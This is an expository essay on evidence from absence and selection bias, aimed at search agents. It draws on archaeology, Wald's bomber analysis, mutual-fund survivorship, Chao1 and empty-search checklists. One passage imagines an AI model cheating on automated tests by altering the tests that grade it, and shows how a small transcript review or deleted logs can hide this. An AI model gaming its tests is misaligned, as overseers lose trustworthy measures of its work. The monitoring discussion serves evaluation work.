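A user has less reason to take an agent's estimate on trust, so the agent needs to explain why it expected a record, though it does not always need precise figures. If $d$ could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, an empty search lowers an even chance to somewhere between 44% and just under 50%, and the agent can safely report that the search settled very little. If $d$ could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.99, the chance falls to between 17% and 1%, which could mean either reasonable doubt or near certainty that the thing did not exist. Good estimates of $d$ therefore matter most when an agent claims that something did not exist.

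### Why archaeologists trust absence

An argument from silence is good only if it meets a condition the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls "epistemic coverage". As Wallach paraphrases it, the person making the inference must be able to say that good evidence would have reached them by now if the claim were true. This condition can fail for recent events. An accident that happened last week may take a year to appear in a journal, so an agent that searches journals today has no coverage of it.

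Wallach argues that archaeologists often have such coverage, and that this justifies their habit of drawing conclusions from absence. One of his cases is Et-Tell, a mound that scholars generally identified as Ai, a city that Joshua's army destroys in the Bible. Judith Marquet-Krause excavated it in the early 1930s and reported remains from earlier and later periods but none from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, when the conquest would have taken place. This persuaded many scholars that the biblical events had not happened. Thirty years later Joseph Callaway dug a larger area and confirmed her result. He also dug test pits at other possible sites of Ai and found that nobody had lived there in the relevant period either.

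Wallach gives two reasons for trusting such a result. Settlers leave many objects behind, and stone and pottery last. Excavations are also thorough, because diggers divide the ground into small squares and try to recover every artifact. The remains from other periods at Et-Tell are a further reason, since pottery evidently survived in that soil and the excavators could recognize it.

Archaeologists also have to allow for false records, because old pottery moves around. If $f$ is the chance of finding a stray object at a site where nobody lived at the time, the rule becomes

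$$\text{odds after finding nothing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

Wallach illustrates this with an excavation that has an 80% chance of detecting a trace if one is there, and a 10% chance that an uninhabited site contains a stray trace. That makes $d$ 0.8 and $f$ 0.08, and an empty dig lowers the probability of habitation from 50% to 18%. Walking over the surface and looking for objects might detect only 20% of traces, so finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 45%. These figures are illustrative and were not measured at Et-Tell, but they show that the method of search can matter as much as the site.

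At Et-Tell, Marquet-Krause mentioned a few sherds that might be from the Middle Bronze Age, and another archaeologist reported one from the Late Bronze Age. Archaeologists later dismissed these as out of place. That is reasonable when the question is whether a town stood there, because a stray sherd can end up at a site that had no town. It would be dangerous for an agent to dismiss isolated exceptions this way when it wants to write "never", because a single well-documented exception makes that claim false.

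### What absence cannot settle

Wallach limits this defense in several ways. Nomads carry little and move often, so their camps may leave nothing that archaeologists can find. In southern Africa, surveyors looked for Khoe herding sites in areas where written accounts had placed the herders, and found none. Anyone relying on the surveys alone might have concluded that the herders were never there.

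A result from one place also may not hold in others. For many years, archaeologists found no sign of people before about 13,500 years ago at many of the sites they examined in the Americas, which supported the theory that nobody had arrived earlier. Later discoveries at other sites strongly challenged the theory. An agent takes the same risk when it searches only English-language news and concludes that something has not happened anywhere.

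Finding nothing is stronger evidence against many instances than against a few. The weak search for lost parcels had a 0.072 probability of detecting each one. If one parcel went missing, the agent would find nothing 93% of the time. If 50 did, and the chances of finding each were independent, it would find nothing only $0.928^{50}$, or about 2%, of the time. An empty search is therefore good evidence against 50 losses but almost no evidence against a single loss. This helps explain Wallach's confidence that no flowering plants existed in the Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, if sediments from all over the world contain none. Widespread flowering plants would have had many chances to leave a trace.

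The calculation fails if a single cause could hide all the losses at once. For example, if a courier company kept its records on paper and nobody scanned them, the agent would find none of the 50.

### Brewer's objection

Brewer objects that geologists reason from absence even where they should expect little evidence to have survived. The example is the start of plate tectonics, for which proposed dates range over billions of years. Geologists think that a rock called blueschist forms only where one plate slides under another, and they find it only in the record of roughly the last billion years. They also find two other signs of moving plates only in that period. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began then. His opponents reply that older blueschist may have eroded, that a hotter Earth may have recycled its crust faster, or that plates may once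 have moved without producing blueschist.

On the account that Sober and Wallach share, the absence of very old rocks can be only weak evidence, because so few survive. Brewer thinks geologists should still treat the absence as evidence, for a practical reason. Doing so gives them a hypothesis to work with and prompts them to examine its assumptions, such as whether erosion destroys all these rocks equally. If they dismissed the absence as negligible, they might never examine those assumptions.

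The probabilistic account can answer much of this. Stern does consider the chance of survival, and argues that it was high. Erosion should affect the three signs differently, yet their frequencies rise and fall together. Other signs of plate tectonics also survive from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, so signs from the quieter interval that followed should have survived too. The remains from earlier and later periods at Et-Tell support the excavators' conclusion in the same way. Brewer points out that both of Stern's arguments could fail, for instance if some catastrophe destroyed the evidence from that interval alone. But the probabilistic account would treat this as a dispute about the detection probability.

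Brewer's practical reason is also a better reason to investigate a hypothesis than to believe it. A geologist can work out what would follow from an early start to plate tectonics while thinking an early start unlikely. Brewer replies that Bayesians already define belief as a readiness to act as if something were true. But a geologist who spends a year testing a hypothesis is not betting that it is true, since doubt about the answer may be the reason to test it.

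Under the probabilistic account, the investigation is worthwhile because learning about preservation can change the conclusion a great deal, even if nobody finds another rock. Suppose $d$ is either 0.9 or 0.1, and both seem equally likely before the search. The average is 0.5, so finding nothing lowers a 50% probability of existence to 33%. If geologists then discover that such rocks nearly always survive, the probability falls to 9%. If they discover that the rocks seldom survive, it rises to 47%.

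Brewer is still right that somebody has to take an absence seriously before anyone will examine the reasons for it. An agent that finds an unexpected gap should ask why it exists, and perhaps look for figures on how often such events go unreported. In the meantime, it should not tell its user that the event did not happen.

### Questions for an agent that has found nothing

Suppose a user asks whether a particular hospital has ever sent out a live pathogen by mistake, and the agent's searches find no case. Before it answers "no", the agent should work through these questions:

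1. What record would the mistake have left, and who would have made it? If the agent cannot name a type of document, such as an inspection report or a notice to the recipient, it has no grounds for expecting to find one.
2. Did the agent search where that document would be, and has there been time for it to appear? If the inspectorate does not publish its reports, a web search could have found only second-hand accounts.
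3. Did the people who made the source intend to include every such mistake? The inspectorate's definition may leave out a parcel that arrived intact.
4. Does the source show comparable mistakes by other hospitals? If it shows none from anywhere, the agent should suspect the source before it praises the hospitals.
5. At which step was a record most likely to disappear? The chance of getting past that step is the most that $d$ can be.
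6. Does the answer have to exclude a single mistake, or only a pattern of them? The agent may have enough evidence to doubt that the hospital did this every month and too little to say that it never did.
7. How likely was the mistake before the search? If the agent would have answered "probably not" without searching, it should give that earlier reason and say how little the search added.

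## Estimating how common something is from a selected sample

An agent that searches for laboratory accidents will usually find some, and its user may want to know how common each type is. Counting the documents isn't enough, because the search is more likely to find some accidents than others. If the agent knows roughly how much more likely, it can correct the count with simple arithmetic. A statistician made this kind of correction for data on bombers during the Second World War, and his work is now famous.

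### The bombers that came back

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that got through some filter while ignoring those that did not. In the usual story, American officers in 1943 noticed that bombers were returning with many bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armor the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, told them to armor the engines instead, because planes hit there were not coming back.

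In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman looked for evidence of this conversation. He found two vague passages in a memoir by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, neither of which names Wald, and eight technical memoranda by Wald himself. He concluded that most of the rest of the story was at best "plausible reconstruction". The statistician Stephen Stigler then pointed him to another note by Wallis, which says that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald worked out why this was a mistake. Casselman added a postscript admitting that his indignation had been overblown, though he still cites no record of Wald telling anyone to armor the engines. He had based his doubts on a lack of evidence in a small set of documents, and one more document removed a good part of them.

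Wald's wartime memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), give a method for estimating how dangerous a hit on each part of a plane is and demonstrate it on invented data. In the example, 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 hits in total. The engines make up 27% of the exposed area but have only 19% of the hits. If enemy fire lands evenly across the plane, some engine hits are missing from the data, most likely because the planes that took them went down.

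To get from there to a probability, Wald first needed $q$, the chance that a plane survives a single hit anywhere. He assumed that enemy fire brought down every lost plane and that earlier hits don't make later ones more dangerous. Then only a fraction $q^j$ of the planes that took $j$ hits came back, so dividing the number that returned with $j$ hits by $q^j$ recovers the number that took $j$ hits. In the example, 68 planes returned with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Another 240 returned with none, so the other 160 must all have taken at least one:

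$$\frac{68}{q}+\frac{29}{q^2}+\frac{12}{q^3}+\frac{10}{q^4}=160.$$

This gives a $q$ of about 0.85. For a particular part, Wald multiplied $q$ by the part's share of the hits on returning planes and divided by its share of all hits. For the engines that is $0.85 \times 0.193 / 0.269 = 0.61$, so an engine hit brings the plane down 39% of the time. The fuselage has 35% of the area and 39% of the observed hits, so a hit there brings the plane down 5% of the time. In the last memorandum, Wald remarks that such results can guide the placing of armor, which is the closest his text comes to the legend.

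Wald was clear that nobody could tell which parts of a plane were most vulnerable from the returning planes alone. Suppose all the hits on them are in one area. Either the enemy never hit the rest of the plane, or every hit there was fatal, and the returning planes would look the same in both cases. He therefore needed other evidence of how hits were distributed, such as the spread of the enemy's guns or tests that fired dummy bullets at a plane. Similarly, an agent with 20 search results cannot work out from them both how common something is and how strongly the search favored it.

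### Funds that closed

Investment researchers can measure survivorship bias directly when they recover the missing cases. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares, tend to close or merge into other funds when they do badly, and many databases then drop them. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues assembled data on 2,071 American stock funds that operated at some point between 1962 and 1995. At the end of that period, 1,346 were still operating. The 725 that had disappeared trailed the survivors by about 4% a year.

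Leaving out the closed funds raises the average by less than 4%, since they are a minority. The bias grows with the length of the sample. Carhart and colleagues found that it was 0.07% a year in one-year samples and about 1% in samples longer than 15 years, and 1% a year is a lot of money for an investor comparing funds.

The bias in the average grows as the sample gets longer, because funds seem to close after several bad years rather than one. Suppose a fund does badly from 1980 until it closes in 1983. A researcher who collects data on the funds in business at the end of 1980 will include its bad year, but one who does the same at the end of 1983 will miss the fund entirely. Carhart and colleagues prove that if a single bad year decided closure and returns in different years were independent, the bias would be the same for samples of any length.

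Even they found no returns for 53 of the closed funds, often because these were too small to appear in any published source, so their estimates of the bias are probably too low. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the fund company Dimensional, has more recent figures for alpha, the part of a fund's return that general market movements do not explain. Between 1991 and 2020, the median alpha of actively managed American stock funds was −0.84% a year among survivors and −1.44% among all funds.

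Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided much of the problem by starting with every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and following each one, including those that later merged. An agent can sometimes do the same. To find out how many new biotechnology companies fail, it could take a directory from 2015 and trace every company in it. If it searches for biotechnology companies today, it will mostly find the ones that didn't fail.

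### Correcting a count for selection

Often no old directory exists, and the agent has to correct the count it has. Suppose a user asks how often human error causes laboratory accidents. The agent searches for "laboratory accident human error" and reads 20 investigation reports, 18 of which blame human error. Because the query contained the words "human error", the search engine favored reports that use them, so the agent can't conclude from this sample that human error causes 90% of accidents.

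Let $p$ be the share of all reports that blame human error, $s$ the share in the sample, and $w$ the number of times more likely a report is to be retrieved if it blames human error. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The sample's odds are 18 to 2, or 9. If $w$ is 30, the population's odds are $9/30 = 0.3$, and $p$ is $0.3/1.3$, or about 23%. Human error would then explain fewer than a quarter of accidents, although nine in ten of the retrieved reports blame it. (A report can also be wrong about the cause, which no correction for selection will fix.)

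Suppose there are 1,300 reports, of which 300 cite human error as the cause and 1,000 cite something else. A search that returns 6% of the first group and 0.2% of the second would produce this sample of 18 reports that cite human error and 2 that don't.

The corrected figure is also much less certain than it looks. If 18 out of 20 came from a random sample, the 95% interval for the population share would be about 68% to 99%. Dividing the odds at each end by 30 changes the interval to 7% to 73%. This treats 30 as exact, but the agent probably wouldn't know even whether the true factor was nearer 10 or 50. The estimate is 47% with a factor of 10 and 15% with a factor of 50.

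The agent could roughly estimate $w$ by finding a register that is complete for one region and checking what fraction of each type of report in it the search had retrieved. It could also repeat the search without the words "human error". If the share falls from 90% to 40%, the wording of the first query accounted for much of the 90%. The 40% would still come from a selected sample, but the agent would no longer have chosen reports because they mention human error.

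### When the sample contains none

A count of zero needs a different method, because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied or divided. Suppose a developer runs an AI model on 50,000 automated test tasks and wants to know how often it cheats, for instance by altering the tests that grade its code. A reviewer reads 60 of the transcripts, finds no cheating and writes "no incidents seen".

If the reviewer drew the 60 at random and cheating occurs in a share $p$ of transcripts, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{60}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 4.9%. A higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at about $3/n$ after $n$ random draws with no cases. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.)

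So 60 clean transcripts are compatible with cheating in up to about 2,400 of the 50,000. That may be useful to know if the developer feared cheating in half of them, but it is weak evidence that the model never or rarely cheats. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the reviewer would need about 3,000 random transcripts without an incident.

Suppose the reviewer picked short transcripts because they are quicker to read, but the model cheats mostly on long, difficult tasks. The 4.9% bound then applies only to the kind of sample the reviewer drew. If transcripts with cheating are a tenth as likely to be picked as the others, we can correct the bound by converting it to odds of 0.051 and multiplying by 10. This gives odds of 0.51, or a share of 34%, so the same 60 clean transcripts are compatible with cheating in about 17,000 tasks. If the software deletes a transcript whenever the model tampers with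 its files, no number of clean transcripts can bound how often the model tampers.

The reviewer can also miss cheating in the transcripts they read. If they recognize only half of it, the bound for a random sample doubles to nearly 10%. The developer can check how much the reviewer misses by slipping in some transcripts with known cheating.

Selection bias is unusually easy to fix here because the developer has a complete list of the transcripts and can sample from it at random, or deliberately draw more of the long ones and weight the results accordingly. An agent that summarizes a batch of transcripts should draw the sample this way before it reads any. If somebody else chose the batch, the agent should ask how they chose it, or report only that it found no incidents in 60 transcripts chosen by an unknown method. Even a random sample supports claims only about those 50,000 test tasks, because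 customers may give the model quite different work.

### Why a larger sample may not help

Reading more results from the same search does not solve the problem, just as collecting 2.3 million ballots did not make the *Literary Digest* poll accurate. In the human-error example, if the agent reads 200 reports and the search favors human error as strongly as before, about 180 of them will blame human error, still 90%. An interval that assumes random sampling narrows from 68–99% to roughly 85–94%, so the agent becomes more confident in an estimate that is 67 percentage points too high.

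The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

$$\text{sample average}-\text{population average}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The important term is $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the feature. With the original 20 reports out of 1,300, $f$ is $1/65$, so the square root is 8. The standard deviation is 0.421 and $\rho$ is 0.199. The product of all three is 0.67, the gap between 90% and 23%.

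In a random sample, $\rho$ is zero on average and typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people therefore works about as well for a large country as for a small one, because a larger population increases the square root in the formula but reduces $\rho$ to match. When people select themselves, nothing makes $\rho$ shrink as the population grows, and even a very small $\rho$ can produce a large error.

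Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a $\rho$ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to take part and report their support. Among about 230 million eligible voters, chance alone would typically produce a correlation about 75 times smaller. Meng calculated that with a correlation of −0.005, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

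Later, surveys of Covid-19 vaccination could be checked against official counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) did this for three surveys. One, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran through Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse received about 75,000 every two weeks, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos received about 1,000 a week. In May 2021 the Facebook survey's estimate of the share of adults with at least one dose was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse's was 14 points too high, while the estimate from the Axios-Ipsos poll, the smallest of the three, was much closer.

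Bradley and colleagues calculated that at its worst the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. A random sample of 10 is typically wrong by about 15 points on a question like this. The Facebook survey was wrong by 17 points, although its published margin of error was well under one point.

None of the three was a plain convenience sample. Facebook invited a random selection of its users and the Census Bureau a random selection of addresses, but most of the people they invited did not answer. Ipsos recruited more carefully and supplied internet access to panel members who had none. This is a reason for an agent to look for different routes to the documents before it reads more from the same route. A larger sample does help once it begins to cover most of the population, because the square root in Meng's formula falls to zero as $f$ approaches 1, but a web search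 seldom covers that much.

### Kinds that have not turned up yet

Sometimes the user wants to know how many kinds of a thing exist. Suppose an agent sorts a batch of accident reports by cause. Some causes appear many times, 5 appear exactly twice and 20 appear only once. Presenting this as a full list of causes would be rash, because when so many appear only once, there are probably others that don't appear in the batch at all.

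Ecologists have the same difficulty in counting species, and in 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate that they now call Chao1. Let $k_1$ be the number of kinds seen once and $k_2$ the number seen twice. The number of unseen kinds is then at least about

$$\frac{k_1^2}{2k_2}=\frac{20^2}{2\times 5}=40.$$

The reasoning goes as follows. Suppose that in a batch of this size cause $i$ turns up $\lambda_i$ times on average, and that each appearance is independent of the others. The chances of it turning up zero times, once and twice are then $e^{-\lambda_i}$, $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$ and $\tfrac12\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$. Adding these up over all causes gives the expected numbers of unseen, once-seen and twice-seen causes, $K_0$, $K_1$ and $K_2$. A standard result about sums, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, guarantees that

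$$K_1^2\le K_0\times 2K_2,$$

and dividing by $2K_2$ gives the minimum for $K_0$. The two sides are equal if all causes are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, as one would expect, more than the minimum are missing.

This method is more forgiving than the others in one respect. Causes that the search cannot reach at all affect neither $k_1$ nor $k_2$, so the estimate is still a fair minimum, though it may be far below the true value.

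The estimate is sensitive to counting errors, however. If the agent counts two news stories about one accident as two accidents, a cause seen once becomes a cause seen twice. The counts are then 19 seen once and 6 seen twice, and the estimate drops from 40 to 30. If the agent instead files "needle injury" and "needlestick" as separate causes, one cause seen twice can turn into two seen once. The counts are then 22 and 4, and the estimate rises to about 60. Chance can change the counts by as much, so 40 is a rough estimate of a minimum, and the agent should not report "at least 40 more causes" as a proven fact.

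*Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022), a paper in *Science* that Chao co-wrote, used this approach to estimate how much medieval literature has disappeared. It treated each story as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. The data covered 799 tales of chivalry and heroism in six languages, preserved in 3,648 manuscripts. The paper estimated that only about 9% of the manuscripts have survived but about 68% of the stories, which implies that there were once about 1,170 stories. The survival rate for stories ranged from about 38% in English to 77% in Icelandic and 81% in Irish. The paper's partial explanation is that copies in Iceland and Ireland were spread more evenly across the stories, so fewer stories depended on one or two manuscripts.

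These figures assume that manuscripts survive more or less independently of one another, but a library fire destroys many at once. They also assume that scholars can tell whether two fragments belong to the same story. If scholars mistake fragments of one romance for two stories, they add to the number of stories seen once and inflate the estimated losses. The target population excludes stories that people told but never wrote down. Because Chao1 gives a minimum for what is missing, 68% is best read as a maximum for what survives. Kestemont and colleagues consider their results compatible with the historical evidence, which is reassuring, but there is too little evidence for this to be much of a test.

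### When the selection process is unknown

An agent often has no usable estimate of how its search favored some documents over others. It can still make several kinds of claim.

A selected sample can still establish a minimum count. If the agent has read 18 genuine reports of 18 different accidents that blame human error, at least 18 such accidents have happened, no matter how it found the reports. That may be enough for a user who wants to know whether a type of accident is a real risk, not what share of accidents it accounts for. The agent can also say how it found the sample, as in "18 of the 20 reports I read blamed human error, but I had searched for that phrase".

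If the agent knows the size of the population, it can work out the lowest and highest possible shares. When it has read only 20 of 1,300 reports, this range is too wide to be useful. The other 1,280 might all blame human error or none might, so the true share is somewhere between 1% and almost 100%. But if the agent has read 1,000 of the 1,300 and 900 blame human error, the share must be between 69% and 92%. The agent can then say "most" without assuming anything about how the reports were selected. Wald did something similar for cases where he did not know how hits were distributed over the plane. He calculated the greatest possible danger of an engine hit by assuming that no other part was vulnerable, so engine hits had to account for every loss.

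Knowing only the direction of the bias also helps. If laboratories hide embarrassing accidents and report the rest, the share of embarrassing accidents in the record is probably too low, and the agent can report that share as a minimum with some confidence. It first needs to be sure that no other filter raises the share, since journalists, for example, may well prefer to cover embarrassing accidents.

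The agent can also work out how strong the selection would have to be to make the claim false. In the example with 18 out of 20, the odds in the sample are 18 to 2, or 9, so "most accidents involve human error" is true unless the search favored such reports by a factor of 9 or more (leaving chance aside). After a neutral query, a factor of 9 might seem implausible, and the agent could cautiously keep the claim. After a query that contained the words "human error", the agent should drop the claim. If the agent reports the factor, a reader who knows more about search engines than the agent does can judge whether it is plausible.

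### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

A recent argument about mathematics shows how much a defined population can improve on an impression. In 2026 AI systems began to solve well-known open problems, and some people suspected that the systems were mainly good at finding counterexamples. If a conjecture is that every object of some type has a certain property, a single object without that property refutes it.

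In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August 2026, Gowers observed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then were settled with counterexamples. He gave four cases, including the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. He noted that AI could also prove difficult theorems and did not claim to have found a general rule. But a reader could easily mistake the remark for a claim about AI mathematics as a whole. Problems chosen for their fame are a selected sample, and the refutation of a famous conjecture may attract more attention than an equally difficult proof.

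Gowers also pointed out that it is not obvious what should count as a counterexample. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the statement that for every $N$ there is a larger number that is not such a sum, and the "counterexample" is an $N$ for which every larger number is such a sum. Mathematicians would not describe the theorem that way. Anyone counting counterexamples therefore has to settle on a rule first and apply it to every result, because otherwise they can get almost any share by reclassifying the doubtful cases.

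In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%. This is much better evidence than a list of famous cases because it covers the whole release. But the count still covers only one company's model, working on problems that the company chose.

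djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December, started from the problems. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then checked which had been solved and by whom. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had fallen in the previous six months. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that humans had obtained over the past decade. A problem gets onto this list because mathematicians write about it, whether or not an AI has solved it, so a spectacular refutation has no better chance of being counted than a dull proof.

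In both counts, about four in five AI results are something other than counterexamples. If "mainly" means "more than half the time", AI does not mainly find counterexamples, at least for problems like these. The difference between a fifth and a quarter is much weaker evidence that AI leans towards counterexamples less than humans do. With 60 AI results, for instance, that difference would be three problems. The counts also don't show that Gowers's impression was wrong in August, since the models improved quickly in the autumn and may have become better at proofs.

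"Mainly good at counterexamples" could also mean that AI is more likely to succeed when a counterexample exists than when it has to find a proof. Checking this requires knowing how many of the problems it failed to solve have counterexamples. Suppose a counterexample could settle 400 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems. The model would then have succeeded on 78 of those 400, or about 20%, and on 294 of the other 3,600, or about 8%. Its success rate would be more than twice as high with counterexamples, even though they made up only 21% of its results. If a counterexample could settle 1,200 of the problems, the rates would be 6.5% and 10.5%, and the model would be better at the rest. We don't yet know which is closer to the truth, because most of the 4,000 problems are still open. The human results in djbinder's analysis are a partial substitute, because they come from the same list of problems. People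 who worked on it without AI found counterexamples about as often.

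## Running and reporting a search that finds nothing

A user asked an agent to check that an event had taken place. The agent searched a chat workspace, got no results and replied that the event never happened, although it had. Rajiv Pant (2026) describes the case in *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* and identifies three faults in the search. One query put a person's display name in a field that required an ID, and the software returned an empty list instead of an error. Another query produced so much text that the results went to a separate file, which the agent never opened. The agent had also tested the tool with a query, but the test passed because it left out the faulty filter.

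Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, describe a people-search service that listed 28,417 people under the job level "vp" and none under "vice_president", but returned no error. They gave twelve models ordinary tasks on services like this one. In the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models noticed the problem in 12% and never fixed it. In 41%, they wrongly told the user that nothing existed.

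Designers can prevent some of this. When Li and colleagues put the permitted terms into the machine-readable description of one service, failures fell from 88 out of 88 attempts to 0 out of 89. Agents also tend to be honest about failures they know of. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), an agent that is told its tool failed reports the failure. But as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out, a search tool cannot know that it failed to find something. The agent has to check this itself, and it can do so in a fixed order:

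1. State the claim and its target population.
2. List the sources that would show a counterexample.
3. Vary the vocabulary, the language and the index.
4. Run a positive control, which means searching in the same way for an item known to exist.
5. Open any output that the tool cut short.
6. Estimate what the search missed.
7. Write a bounded claim, which gives the finding together with what the agent searched, how, and over what range.

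### The claim and its sources

Suppose a user asks whether a courier has ever caught an infection from a laboratory parcel. Before the agent reads any results, it should settle whether a worker in a sorting depot counts as a courier, whether an infection without symptoms counts, and which countries and years the user cares about.

Next the agent lists the documents that a courier's infection would probably have produced, such as a report to a workplace-safety agency, a compensation claim, a case report in a medical journal or a story in a local paper. It won't have access to some of these. If compensation claims are confidential, for example, the agent should note that now, because its final report will have to mention it.

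The source also has to cover the right period. Pant wanted to know whether two of his draft articles had ever been public. Neither was in a complete listing of the 454 posts on his websites, but the listing showed only what was online at the time. The drafts could have been public before then, and one of them mentioned an earlier accidental release.

### Words the searcher did not think of

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much a careful search can miss. They used just under 40,000 documents from a real lawsuit, stored on a computer that could search their full text. Two defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into queries. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer who wrote the request stated in writing that the search had found more than 75% of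 the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the collection that were likely to contain missed documents, and asked the lawyers to judge the samples without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests they measured, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents on average. That figure is an upper limit, because the parts they did not sample could contain more missed documents.

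Of the documents the lawyers received, 79% were relevant, which gave them some reason to feel confident. But the share of results that are relevant doesn't measure how many relevant documents a search missed.

For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with several names, but other documents called it an "event", an "incident", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People who might have been to blame tended to use the milder words, so the query was most likely to miss what they wrote. An agent searching for laboratory accidents has the same problem. Manheim and Lewis, for instance, call them "exposure events".

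The searchers could hardly have guessed some of the other terms. Blair and Maron traced one device through the names "trap correction", "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They found the fourth name by looking up the inventor's own documents. The search took more than 40 hours, and they stopped only because they ran out of time.

An agent that tries synonyms from memory may never find the term a source uses. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models retried an empty search for people in information security with "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service's term was "it", for information technology. Models tried a different value in 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those retries worked. A better approach is to open a record known to be relevant, see how the source labels it, and search for that label.

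Longer queries can miss more relevant documents. In a hypothetical example from Blair and Maron, a query requires two words. The searcher has a 0.6 probability of thinking of the first word, and a relevant document has a 0.7 probability of containing it. For the second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The search therefore finds only $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 13\%$ of the relevant documents. Many modern search engines match meanings as well as words and do not require every term, so they should miss fewer.

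But it has not disappeared. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 requests for all the computer science papers of a certain kind. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, found 65% of the papers after an average of 64 tool calls, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42%. GPT-5.6-Sol's queries averaged three words and Gemini's five, and Pan and colleagues suggest that short queries in many different wordings helped.

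Pan and colleagues also tested search engines on a larger set of requests. On average, the first 100 results from Google Search contained 9% of the relevant papers, and the first 100 from Google Scholar contained 8%. The researchers had to combine several search services and follow citations between papers to build their lists of relevant papers. They acknowledge that the lists may still be incomplete, in which case the true percentages would probably be lower.

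### What a positive control proves

Pant's article includes an exercise small enough to check by eye. It has four records:

| Record | Channel | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| M01 | CH01 | 2 January | alpha |
| M02 | CH02 | 2 January | alpha |
| M03 | CH01 | 3 January | beta |
| M04 | CH01 | 4 January | alpha |

A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January correctly returns nothing. To check this without reading the table, an agent could search for "alpha" with no filters. That returns three records, which shows that the tool works, but it would miss a broken date filter. This was the mistake in the case of the real event. The right control is a search for "beta" in CH01 on 3 January, which should return M03. If it does, both filters let through a record that they should.

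The control does not show that the agent picked the right word or the right collection. If somebody had written "first letter of the Greek alphabet" in CH01 on 3 January, the control would pass but the search for "alpha" would miss it. The empty result is conclusive in this exercise because there are only four records and the search covers them all.

For the question about couriers, the 2003 West Nile virus accident in Columbus is a natural control. If the agent's searches don't find it, they probably wouldn't find an infected courier either. But the agent has to keep the rest of the query unchanged. If it searches for "courier infected parcel" and then checks the tool with "Columbus West Nile virus 2003", it has tested a much easier search.

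With enough controls, an agent can estimate its search's detection probability. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three search filters for clinical trials on 1,456 trials that earlier reviews had included. The filters found 98%, 94% and 91% of them, although all three missed several trials from one review. Such figures are probably too high for trials that nobody has found yet, because reviewers had already found these 1,456. An agent should therefore include some obscure controls. A search that finds the Columbus accident, which exposed 50 people, may still miss an accident that exposed only one.

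### Results the tool held back

Tools often return only part of what they find. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then calls "the records". In Pant's exercise, a search for "alpha" displays one match and marks the output as incomplete. The agent can't conclude anything about the other matches until it removes the limit.

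Pant notes that ripgrep, a program for searching files, normally skips hidden files, binary files and files that the user has told other software to ignore. Even when an agent uses it to search a local folder, the search may therefore be incomplete.

A tool can also return too many results. In Li and colleagues' people-search service, a query with a badly formatted company size returned 160,884 results, exactly as many as with no company size, because the service had ignored the filter. An agent can detect this by running the query with and without the filter and comparing the counts.

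### Estimating how much is missing

An agent's impression of how much it has found is unreliable. In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models the opening of a Wikipedia article and asked them to search for the rest of its passages. The best model found 42.5%, and the best result on surveys of machine-learning research was 29.2%. Most of the models were small or older, and current ones may do better.

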